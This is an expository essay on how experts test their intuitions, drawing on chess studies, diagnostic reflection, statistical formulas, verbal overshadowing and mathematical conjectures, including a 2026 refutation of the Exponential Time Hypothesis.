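A doctor who feels that a positive result means the patient is probably ill can correct this with a few lines of arithmetic. But a derivation is a useful check only for someone who can carry it out, and many doctors get the arithmetic wrong. According to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026), researchers have found for many years that even medical experts fail at such problems.

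Most experts who doubt an intuition do something less formal and simply think about it for longer.

### Does thinking longer improve a chess move?

In 2012, the psychologist Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked chess players to think aloud for five minutes about each of a set of positions. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with the one the player finally chose. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that the stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836, on a scale where beginners are below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. In both groups, the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions. This is how often players kept their first move:

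| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

Strong players mostly stayed with their first idea in easy positions, but in difficult ones they changed their minds about as often as weaker players.

*Intuition in chess* (2023), a study of world-class players, raises a problem with this method. Players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move (an average of 3.1 minutes in de Groot's sample and 2.3 in one of Gobet's). Some of the "first" moves may therefore have followed a good deal of thought, in which case the experiment probably understates how much thinking adds to a purely intuitive choice.

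Other researchers have tested a rule called take-the-first, which is different from take-the-best. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed in 2003 that experienced people tend to think of good options before bad ones, so they can choose well by coming up with a few and taking the first. If the rule is right, further thought should add little for an expert.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 34 chess players and four positions. Players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess program, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move). Across all players, the average rating rose from 3.05 for the fast choices to 3.36 for the slow ones. The ten masters, whose chess ratings averaged 2506, did not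 improve with time. They were also the only group whose first idea was reliably better than their second and third.

That result fits take-the-first, but it comes from ten people and four positions. The test of whether extra time helped masters less than other players also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07; the usual threshold is 0.05).

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players. These players kept their first move 37.3 per cent of the time, and their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that take-the-first becomes reliable only at a higher level of skill. They also write that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but the experts' moves had an average rating of 2.32 under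 time pressure and 2.93 without it, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Tournament games provide better evidence about the very best players. Vidulich and Tsang studied games that 20 grandmasters played at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999, at about three minutes per move. They compared these with blitz games between the same opponents, at about 7.5 seconds per move, using a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best available. The average loss was 0.20 of a pawn per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the blitz games, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse at blitz. These players clearly gained from having more time, though a loss of 0.38 of a pawn is still impressive for a few seconds' thought.

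Vidulich and Tsang also studied seven players in world championship matches. Moves made in under a minute generally lost less than slower moves, until the players ran short of time and their fast moves became much worse. This is probably because champions choose to move quickly when a position is easy. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports a similar skill in online players, who think longer in positions where calculation is more useful. An expert's sense of when to check an intuition may therefore be a compiled intuition too.

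### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Thinking for longer doesn't help much if the expert's first idea determines what they think about. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) showed that this can happen to strong chess players without their noticing.

The players had to find the shortest route to checkmate. One route was a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king that its own pieces have boxed in. It took five moves. A less familiar route took only three. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find it then saw a second version of the position, in which one bishop stood on a different square and made the smothered mate impossible. Weaker players saw only this second version. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), by the same three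 psychologists, reports how many players found the three-move mate:

| Skill level | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate impossible |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar solution on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. The two groups are three standard deviations apart, or 600 rating points. The usual rating formula gives the weaker player's expected score in a game between them as:

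1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03

To find out why, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. These players also said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They spent little time looking at the squares needed for the three-move solution, and none of them found it.

Deliberation may therefore fail as an independent check. The pattern that suggested the first idea also guided the search for alternatives, so the players' conviction that they had looked elsewhere was weak evidence that they had. A second person may do better, but only if nobody has told them the first idea. Players took 37 seconds on average to solve the altered position when they saw it first, and 78 seconds when they had already seen the smothered mate.

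The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions with a familiar-looking attack. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In the other three, it was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. Experts seem to be better at noticing that a familiar idea fails than at looking past one that works reasonably well. Only one position tested whether they could look past a good move, but the difference is plausible because a player can reject a bad move by following it until something goes wrong, as Klein's fire commanders do when they imagine carrying out a plan, while improving on a good move requires thinking of a different one.

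### Second thoughts about a diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can resemble the smothered mate, because it often explains most of the patient's symptoms. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* describes a 2010 experiment by Silvia Mamede and colleagues with 36 residents (doctors in specialist training). The residents first judged whether a suggested diagnosis was right in six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, some of which looked like the earlier ones but were caused by different diseases.

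After seeing one case of a disease, second-year residents were more likely to mistakenly diagnose it in later cases that resembled it, according to a Health Imaging report on a *JAMA* study. They scored an average of 1.55 out of 4 on these lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents did not show this pattern, perhaps because they relied less on recognition.

The residents then went back to the misleading cases and used a procedure called deliberate reflection. They listed the findings that supported their first diagnosis, those that contradicted it and those they would have expected but did not see. They then suggested alternatives, examined each in the same way and ranked them all. Their accuracy improved. The procedure addresses the chess players' problem because it requires doctors to think of other diagnoses and look for evidence about each.

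Reflection also requires relevant knowledge. In a later experiment, it helped residents avoid mistakes caused by striking but irrelevant symptoms, but it did not help medical students. The students may have known too little to think of the right alternative diagnosis.

Telling doctors to slow down is much less effective. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked 204 residents to diagnose 20 cases. They told one group to work quickly and the other to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45 per cent right. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate. But doctors, like chess champions, are probably quick when a case is easy, so this doesn't mean that hurrying helps.

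*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a 2019 review of 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals, reports an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations for guided reflection (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). That would move a doctor from the middle of a group to about the 65th percentile. This is a useful improvement, but most such experiments use written cases, and researchers often choose cases that are likely to mislead.

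Going back to the case may matter more than the details of the procedure. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues asked 167 physicians in Switzerland to diagnose difficult cases and then look at them again. Some searched for evidence for their diagnosis, some for evidence against it and some for both, while others had no special instructions. Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between the groups, so looking for contrary evidence was not clearly better than simply reading the case again.

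*From Classroom to Clinic*, a 2025 review of training in orthopaedics, describes a study of 79 residents who received cases with a diagnosis already attached. Reflection lowered the rate at which they accepted a misleading diagnosis from 25.9 to 17.6 per cent. It also raised their accuracy from 49.1 to 62.0 per cent when the attached diagnosis was right, so it didn't just make them more suspicious.

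*Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) is a larger study, covering 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 medical students. The students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in cases they got right and 6.2 minutes in cases they got wrong. The study doesn't show whether the extra time helped, because more careful reading may have led to better diagnoses, or better students may simply have been more thorough.

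Sometimes the intuition is itself a doubt, as when a doctor has settled on a diagnosis but feels that something doesn't fit. *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Isoda, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that doctors put this feeling into words and use it to think of other diagnoses. Trials would have to show whether this works, but it fits Ralli's advice to use an intuition as a guide to where to look.

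### Finding the cues behind a nurse's intuition

Experts can't always put a feeling into words by themselves. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections early needed help to explain how they did it. Kahneman and Klein recount that Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) identified some of the nurses' cues through a type of interview called cognitive task analysis.

The interviewer asks the nurse to describe one particular baby, because an expert asked for general reasons may invent them. The interviewer goes through the events in order, asking what the nurse noticed at each point, and can then look for signs that come up in several nurses' accounts. Some of the signs that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone reasoning from what they knew about adults would have got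 these wrong.

Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and developed a training programme for new nurses. Teachers could now explain what experienced nurses had learned over years at the bedside.

It was also something researchers could test. The interviews alone can't show how reliable a sign is, because nurses are likely to remember the babies who turned out to be ill. Suppose that 20 out of 200 babies have an infection and that 16 of the 20 are unusually sleepy. If 10 per cent of the 180 healthy babies are just as sleepy, the sign is valuable:

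16 / (16 + 18) ≈ 0.47

A sleepy baby then has a 47 per cent chance of having an infection, compared with 10 per cent for babies in general. But if 80 per cent of the healthy babies are sleepy too, the sign is worthless:

16 / (16 + 144) = 0.10

Both cases would produce the same stories about sick babies. The interview recovers an unstated premise, but to find out whether it is true, someone has to record the sign in every baby and compare it with the blood test results.

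### Experts against formulas

Once the cues are on a list, a formula can combine them. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at university and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had but were more accurate in almost every study.

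William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies in health and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal. A formula is therefore a good standard for judging experts, even though it often does no better than they do.

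Such comparisons can also reveal that experience has produced little skill, as with the stockbrokers and clinical psychologists in Shanteau's review. Cokely and Feltz (2014) write in *Expert intuition* that some wine tasters also show no superior performance on the essential tasks of their profession. Asking these professionals for their reasons could not have revealed this.

Lewis Goldberg (1970) compared experts with formulas built from their own judgments. Twenty-nine clinicians used scores on 11 personality test scales to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and built a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

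The improvement was small. According to a 1979 summary by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, the average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas that imitated them. A formula that gave every scale equal weight did slightly better, at 0.34, and one based on the patients' actual diagnoses reached 0.46.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

It seems odd that a copy could be better than the original. The lens model, which grew out of Brunswik's work on perception, explains how this happens. A judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, much as someone sees a distant object through a lens. In its simplest form, the model gives the judge's accuracy as:

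accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. R_e measures how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the outcome. G measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one. R_s measures how consistently the judge follows their own weighting, so it falls when the judge is tired, distracted or in a different mood.

Suppose that G is 0.9, R_e is 0.7 and R_s is 0.8:

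judge: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

model of the judge: 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63

The model uses the judge's slightly mistaken weights but applies them the same way every time, so its R_s is 1. A formula that also had the best weights would reach 0.70. Kahneman and Klein report that a large review by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) found strong support for this effect and for inconsistency as its explanation.

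In this example, experience has taught the judge nearly the right weights, and most of the avoidable error comes from applying those weights inconsistently. Giving the judge the same case twice, some weeks apart, would reveal the inconsistency. Retracing the judge's reasoning would not, because the reasons might sound good every time.

A model of a judge copies the judge's mistakes about the cues, so it isn't an independent check on what the judge believes. If a clinician wrongly thinks one scale indicates psychosis, the model will also weight that scale toward psychosis. To correct the mistake, someone has to compare the model's weights with outcomes.

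The simple formula also assumes that whatever the model leaves out is noise. An expert may instead be responding to something real that isn't among the cues. The full version of the lens model therefore has another term:

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

C measures how well the part of the judgement that the model misses matches the part of the outcome that the cues don't predict. With the numbers above, the judge's accuracy becomes:

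0.50 + C × 0.71 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50 + 0.43C

A judge is as accurate as the formula fitted to their own past judgments when C is about 0.3. A nurse who notices a baby's colour may reach this level if the formula uses only temperature and heart rate. A clinician who sees only the 11 scores the formula uses is less likely to reach it.

Meehl gave an example of when to overrule a formula. If it predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that they have just broken a leg, we should ignore the prediction. But experts may treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind. An organisation can check this by recording each time an expert overrules the formula and comparing the expert's prediction and the formula's with what happened.

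### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

Asking experts to explain a good intuition can also damage it. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams and rate them. Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who didn't give reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who did. Wilson and Schooler think that the students listed reasons that were easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then changed their opinions to fit.

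Agreement with trained tasters is a debatable measure of how well someone judges jam, and the students were not experts. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found a similar effect with a clearer measure and more knowledgeable people. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners in a tournament than fans who didn't. Nobody seems to have repeated the jam experiment on a large scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

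The evidence about memory for faces is stronger. Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. In the first experiment, 38 per cent of those who had described the robber picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

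Dozens of laboratories repeated the study in a joint project published in 2014. People who described the face just before looking at the photographs were 16 percentage points less likely to identify the robber. When people described it soon after the video and then waited 20 minutes, the difference was only 4 points. The effect is therefore real but smaller than it first seemed, and it depends on timing. The robber was always among the photographs, so describing him may have made people more reluctant to choose anyone rather than worse at recognising him.

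The risk is probably greatest for judgements that don't break down easily into parts. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two experiments with such tasks, one about basketball and one about spotting fake designer handbags. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. The dermatologists who did worse when they read a list of features before seeing the photograph may have had the same problem.

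Experts can avoid this damage by writing down their intuitive judgement before they analyse it. A doctor can note a first diagnosis and their confidence in it, work through the alternatives, and then note a second diagnosis. After a few hundred patients, the doctor can see from the notes whether the second diagnosis is usually better, and for which kinds of case.

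## Can explicit reasoning check a leap?

A leap has no long record of similar cases to support it, but some leaps are easy to check. Suppose someone wants to write 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers. The obvious method is to divide it by each prime number in turn, which takes 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that works. But anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it in a few seconds, because 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

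The mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051 in a school competition. He recalled in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he spent too long looking for a trick and had no time left for trial division. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who suddenly sees this has had an insight, but they would confirm the answer with the same multiplication as someone who made a lucky guess.

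P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, is about this gap. Roughly, it is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson also describes it as the question of whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best method.

How easy a hunch is to check depends on its content. Multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to show that 8051 is not prime, but showing by division that 8053 is prime requires trying all 24 primes below 90.

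### Where an idea came from and whether it is right

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how a person comes to have an idea, from the context of justification, which is how they show that it is true. If an idea has a checkable result, people can accept or reject it without knowing how someone came up with it.

The chemist August Kekulé said in 1890 that he had thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake biting its own tail. Historians disagree about whether to believe him, but the structure can be tested whether or not the story is true. Benzene has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. If the carbons form a ring with one hydrogen each, all the hydrogens are in equivalent positions, so replacing one with chlorine can produce only one compound. Replacing two can produce three,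 because the chlorines can be on neighboring carbons, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other. Chemists found exactly one compound with one chlorine and three with two.

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson objected in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that scientists also need reasons to take an idea seriously before they have tested it. This is a good point, because checking takes time and most people have more ideas than they can check. An idea's origin can help them decide where to start. In *The Role of Insight in Mathematical Problem-Solving*, Xiao, Yu and Beeman gave 46 students seven competition problems and asked them to mark any moment of insight as they worked. Students were more confident and more likely to get a problem right when they had an insight while solving it. That may be a reason to try the sudden idea first, though how it felt no longer matters once there is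 a proof.

### A check that takes five seconds

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, then:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

x = 0.05

The decision researcher Shane Frederick found that about half of students at Princeton (47 of 93) and 56 per cent at the University of Michigan (164 of 293) got this problem wrong. In a 2005 paper, he reported that people who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 per cent of others would solve it, while people who correctly answered 5 cents estimated 62 per cent, apparently because they had noticed the mistake others could make.

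In 59 studies with 72,310 participants, Andrew Meyer and Frederick (2023) tried many kinds of reminders to check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem. People often still gave the wrong answer, and many kept it even when they saw simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The likely reason is attribute substitution, in which people read "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1". Someone who misreads the question this way and checks only the total will find nothing wrong, because a $1 bat and a 10-cent ball do add up to $1.10.

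### Repeating an experiment with half as many people

Experts can make equally confident mistakes in their own field. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 researchers to imagine that an experiment with 20 subjects had supported their theory, with a result of z = 2.23. The researchers then estimated how likely it was that a test of ten more subjects would give a statistically significant result on its own.

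Here z measures how far a result is from what we would expect if there were no effect. The question specified a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only and counts a result as significant if z is above 1.645. If an effect is a given number of standard deviations in size, the expected z is that number multiplied by the square root of the number of subjects. The first experiment therefore suggests:

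effect = 2.23 / √20 ≈ 0.50

expected z with ten subjects = 0.50 × √10 ≈ 1.58

The expected result, 1.58, falls just short of 1.645. Actual results would vary around 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of a significant result is about 0.47.

The researchers' median answer was 0.85, and only nine of the 84 answered between 0.40 and 0.60. An 85 per cent chance of success would have required about 29 new subjects.

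The calculation assumes that the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested. Allowing for uncertainty about the effect's size, with no prior opinion about it, changes the answer only slightly, to 0.48. But researchers tend to follow up large results, and some of those were large partly by luck. If the true effect is 70 per cent of the observed one, the chance falls to about 0.29.

They may have answered an easier question, such as whether the effect would point in the same direction again, which has a 94 per cent chance on the original assumptions. They had little opportunity to learn better from experience, because researchers seldom repeat an experiment enough times to see how often it fails. In 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and found significant results in only 36 per cent of the repetitions, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

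Kahneman and Klein note that participants in the 1971 study, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to compute sample sizes instead of choosing them by intuition. Their advice seems right, because the computation takes a minute and depends on far fewer doubtful assumptions than the intuition does.

### A positive test for a rare disease

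Ward Casscells and two colleagues (1978) put a similar problem to 20 senior physicians, 20 junior doctors and 20 students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive and nothing else is known about them, how likely are they to have the disease?

The arithmetic is the same as for any other medical test, except that the question leaves out how many ill people this one detects. If that proportion is s, testing 1,000 people will give s true positives on average and about 50 false ones (5 per cent of 999):

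chance of disease = s / (s + 50)

If the test never misses a case, s is 1 and the chance is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If it misses half of them, the chance is about 1 per cent. No value of s gives more than 2 per cent, so the most common answer, 95 per cent, is wrong whatever the missing number is. Of the 60 people, 27 gave that answer and only 11 said 2 per cent.

Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked the same question at a Boston hospital and published the results in 2014. Of the 61 people they asked, 27 also said 95 per cent and 14 gave the right answer. The wording of the question makes a bigger difference than the 36 years of medical education between the two studies did. In experiments by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996), 12 per cent of Stanford students solved a version close to the original, but 76 per cent solved one that gave numbers of people instead of percentages and explained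 what a false positive was.

The doctors' intuition may still have been good for their usual patients, because doctors mostly test people who already have symptoms. Suppose a third of patients with certain symptoms have the disease. Among 300 such patients, a test that never misses a case will give 100 true positives and 10 false ones, so 91 per cent of positive results will be correct. A doctor could learn from many such patients that positive results are usually right. Applying that lesson to a programme that screens healthy people is a leap, and the arithmetic shows how large it is.

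### Pólya's conjecture

In mathematics, the strictest check on an idea is a proof, because it covers every case, including those nobody has looked at. Checking many cases isn't enough, as a conjecture by George Pólya shows.

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, counting the 2 twice. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five have an even number (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, where 1 counts as having none). In 1919, Pólya conjectured that if you count up to any number from 2 onwards, the even group is never larger than the odd group.

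Pólya had tested this up to about 1,500, and other mathematicians later tested it into the hundreds of thousands without finding an exception. In 1958, Brian Haselgrove proved that it must fail somewhere. R. Sherman Lehman found an exception two years later, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that the first one is 906,150,257. The conjecture fails only narrowly there, since the even group is never more than 829 ahead in the stretch of numbers that follows.

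The conjecture rested on a huge number of cases with perfect feedback, but it was still a leap, because those cases were all small numbers and the conjecture was about every number. The philosopher Gottlob Frege had warned in 1884 that numbers are poorly suited to generalising from cases, since each has its own peculiarities.

Explicit reasoning gave mathematicians an earlier reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture. In 1942, Albert Ingham proved that the conjecture could be true only if the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfied exact numerical relations that nobody had reason to expect. His proof didn't refute the conjecture, but it was a better guide to whether it was true than testing another hundred thousand cases.

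How well a proof can check an intuition depends on the people who check the proof. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof in his first months as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. Fortnow assumes that a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise, but he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones and trusts the people who have read them.

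A proof assistant such as Lean makes much of this trust unnecessary. The author writes out each step in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a proof checked in Lean overturned a belief that many computer scientists had held for decades about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of n switches, each of which can be on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The goal is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2^n settings, which is about a million for 20 switches and more than 10^30 for 100.

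Researchers have found much faster methods than trying every setting. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives the record as of August 2026 as about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.39n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If they were right, researchers might be able to lower the 0.39, but not below c.

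They were wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm that OpenAI published, whose running time is roughly:

2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

K is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the paper, one of Anthropic's internal AI models found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and this result also has a version in Lean. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then posted simpler proofs.

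About two years earlier, Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing ETH, and he published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Another was "just my opinion". He had a better reason for thinking that no method solves 3-SAT really fast, in what computer scientists call polynomial time. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. He knew of nothing comparable for ETH.

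Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, also pointed to more than 50 years in which the best algorithms had barely improved on brute force, and thought it reasonable to conjecture that the problems really were that hard. Barak (2012), writing about open questions in general in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, said that there can be "too much skepticism in science" and that researchers shouldn't discard all evidence short of proof. But *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, the abstract of an Institute for Advanced Study talk by one of Paturi's collaborators, says there was "no consensus" on whether ETH was true.

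Failed attempts are strong evidence only if the people searching would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Suppose someone starts out thinking that ETH has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it were false, researchers might have had a 90 per cent chance of discovering this by now. Their failure should then raise the probability of ETH to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

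If they had only a 30 per cent chance, it should rise to just 0.59:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59

There were reasons to suspect that the search could miss something. Fortnow had pointed out in Computational Complexity (2018) that showing a problem can't be solved in a given time requires ruling out infinitely many algorithms, while showing that it can takes only one. Researchers trained in the same techniques are also likely to get stuck in the same places. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said some parts of OpenAI's proof were arguably routine but two or three looked alien, according to a Ukrainian report by Syzov (2026).

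Another reason may be that the exception, like the one to Pólya's conjecture, was far outside anyone's experience. If K in the formula is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the new running time beats the old record only for puzzles with more than 2^500 switches. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could have seen a hint of this by trying out programs on real puzzles.

Computer scientists' intuitions about particular techniques were compiled, because each failed attempt showed them where a technique broke down. Their belief that no technique would ever work was a leap from this experience. Only a refutation or a proof could have given decisive feedback on that belief, and for 27 years there was neither.

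Gasarch counts four beliefs of this kind that he held. One has turned out true and three false, two of them only narrowly. He had believed that one problem needs about n² steps and another about n³, but the new algorithms take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Four conjectures are far too few to measure how good experts' intuitions about difficulty are, but they suggest that "this can't get much faster" is a safer claim than "this can't get any faster".

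He also uses a rule of thumb that a final answer should look neat. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he considers how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers must grow with n. In August 2026, the best known exponent was 2.37117, which he thought too ugly to be optimal. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, which he thought "pretty enough" to be optimal. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was, but OpenAI did in November. His rule worked this time, though the exponents 2 and 3 in his two failed beliefs were even neater than 2.25.

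### When a check misses the problem or doesn't exist

A check can share a hidden assumption with the leap it is supposed to test, as when someone misreads the bat-and-ball problem and confirms only that the prices add up. Far more sophisticated reasoning can fail in the same way. Before 2007, many American lenders felt sure that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. They could test a collection of mortgages with a statistical model, but a model based on records from years of rising prices would have contained the same assumption. A second model based on those records would have given similar results and added very little evidence.

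People can also go wrong by rejecting an idea because one argument for it has failed. In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides push them. The physicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak, but he and many geologists also rejected the idea that the continents move. In the 1960s, evidence from the ocean floor persuaded most of them that the continents do move, driven by other forces. Similarly, researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work now that ETH has been refuted, but as Fortnow points out in his Computational Complexity post, this doesn't make their conclusions false. For example, the new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

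In much of strategy, writing and long-range judgement, people cannot check an idea by deriving it from first principles. Amazon could calculate what it would cost to run servers for other companies, but not whether those companies would trust an online shop with their data. A novelist cannot deduce from basic premises whether the book should end with the wedding. People can still look for evidence by running small trials, recording their predictions and imagining that the plan has failed.

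### Small trials

A small trial gives an untested idea some of the feedback it lacks. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) studied this with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders received ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. Half were also taught to state what their idea predicted and test it rigorously, while the rest followed their own intuitions about how to assess it. Over about a year, the founders taught rigorous testing performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. In a later study of 759 firms, founders with this training were more likely to abandon an idea altogether. That is useful if the ideas were bad, but the study couldn't show whether they would have succeeded.

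Trials can also rescue a good idea that experts have passed over. In 2012, an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested a way to lengthen the headlines of advertisements. Ron Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke (2017) report that managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it on some users. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. But Kohavi and colleagues had reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved what they were meant to improve.

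Choosing a sample size by intuition can spoil a trial. Suppose 5 per cent of a website's visitors buy something and a new design would raise this to 5.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard two-sided test, the company needs about 31,000 visitors for each design. A manager who tries the new design on 500 people and sees no improvement has learned almost nothing about whether it works. Some ideas, such as a new telephone network, can't be tried on a small scale at all, because they are of little use to their first few customers.

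### Records of predictions

People need written records partly because they misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

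A record lets people score their confidence as well as count their successes. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an editor gives each of ten books an 80 per cent chance of making a profit, and six do:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

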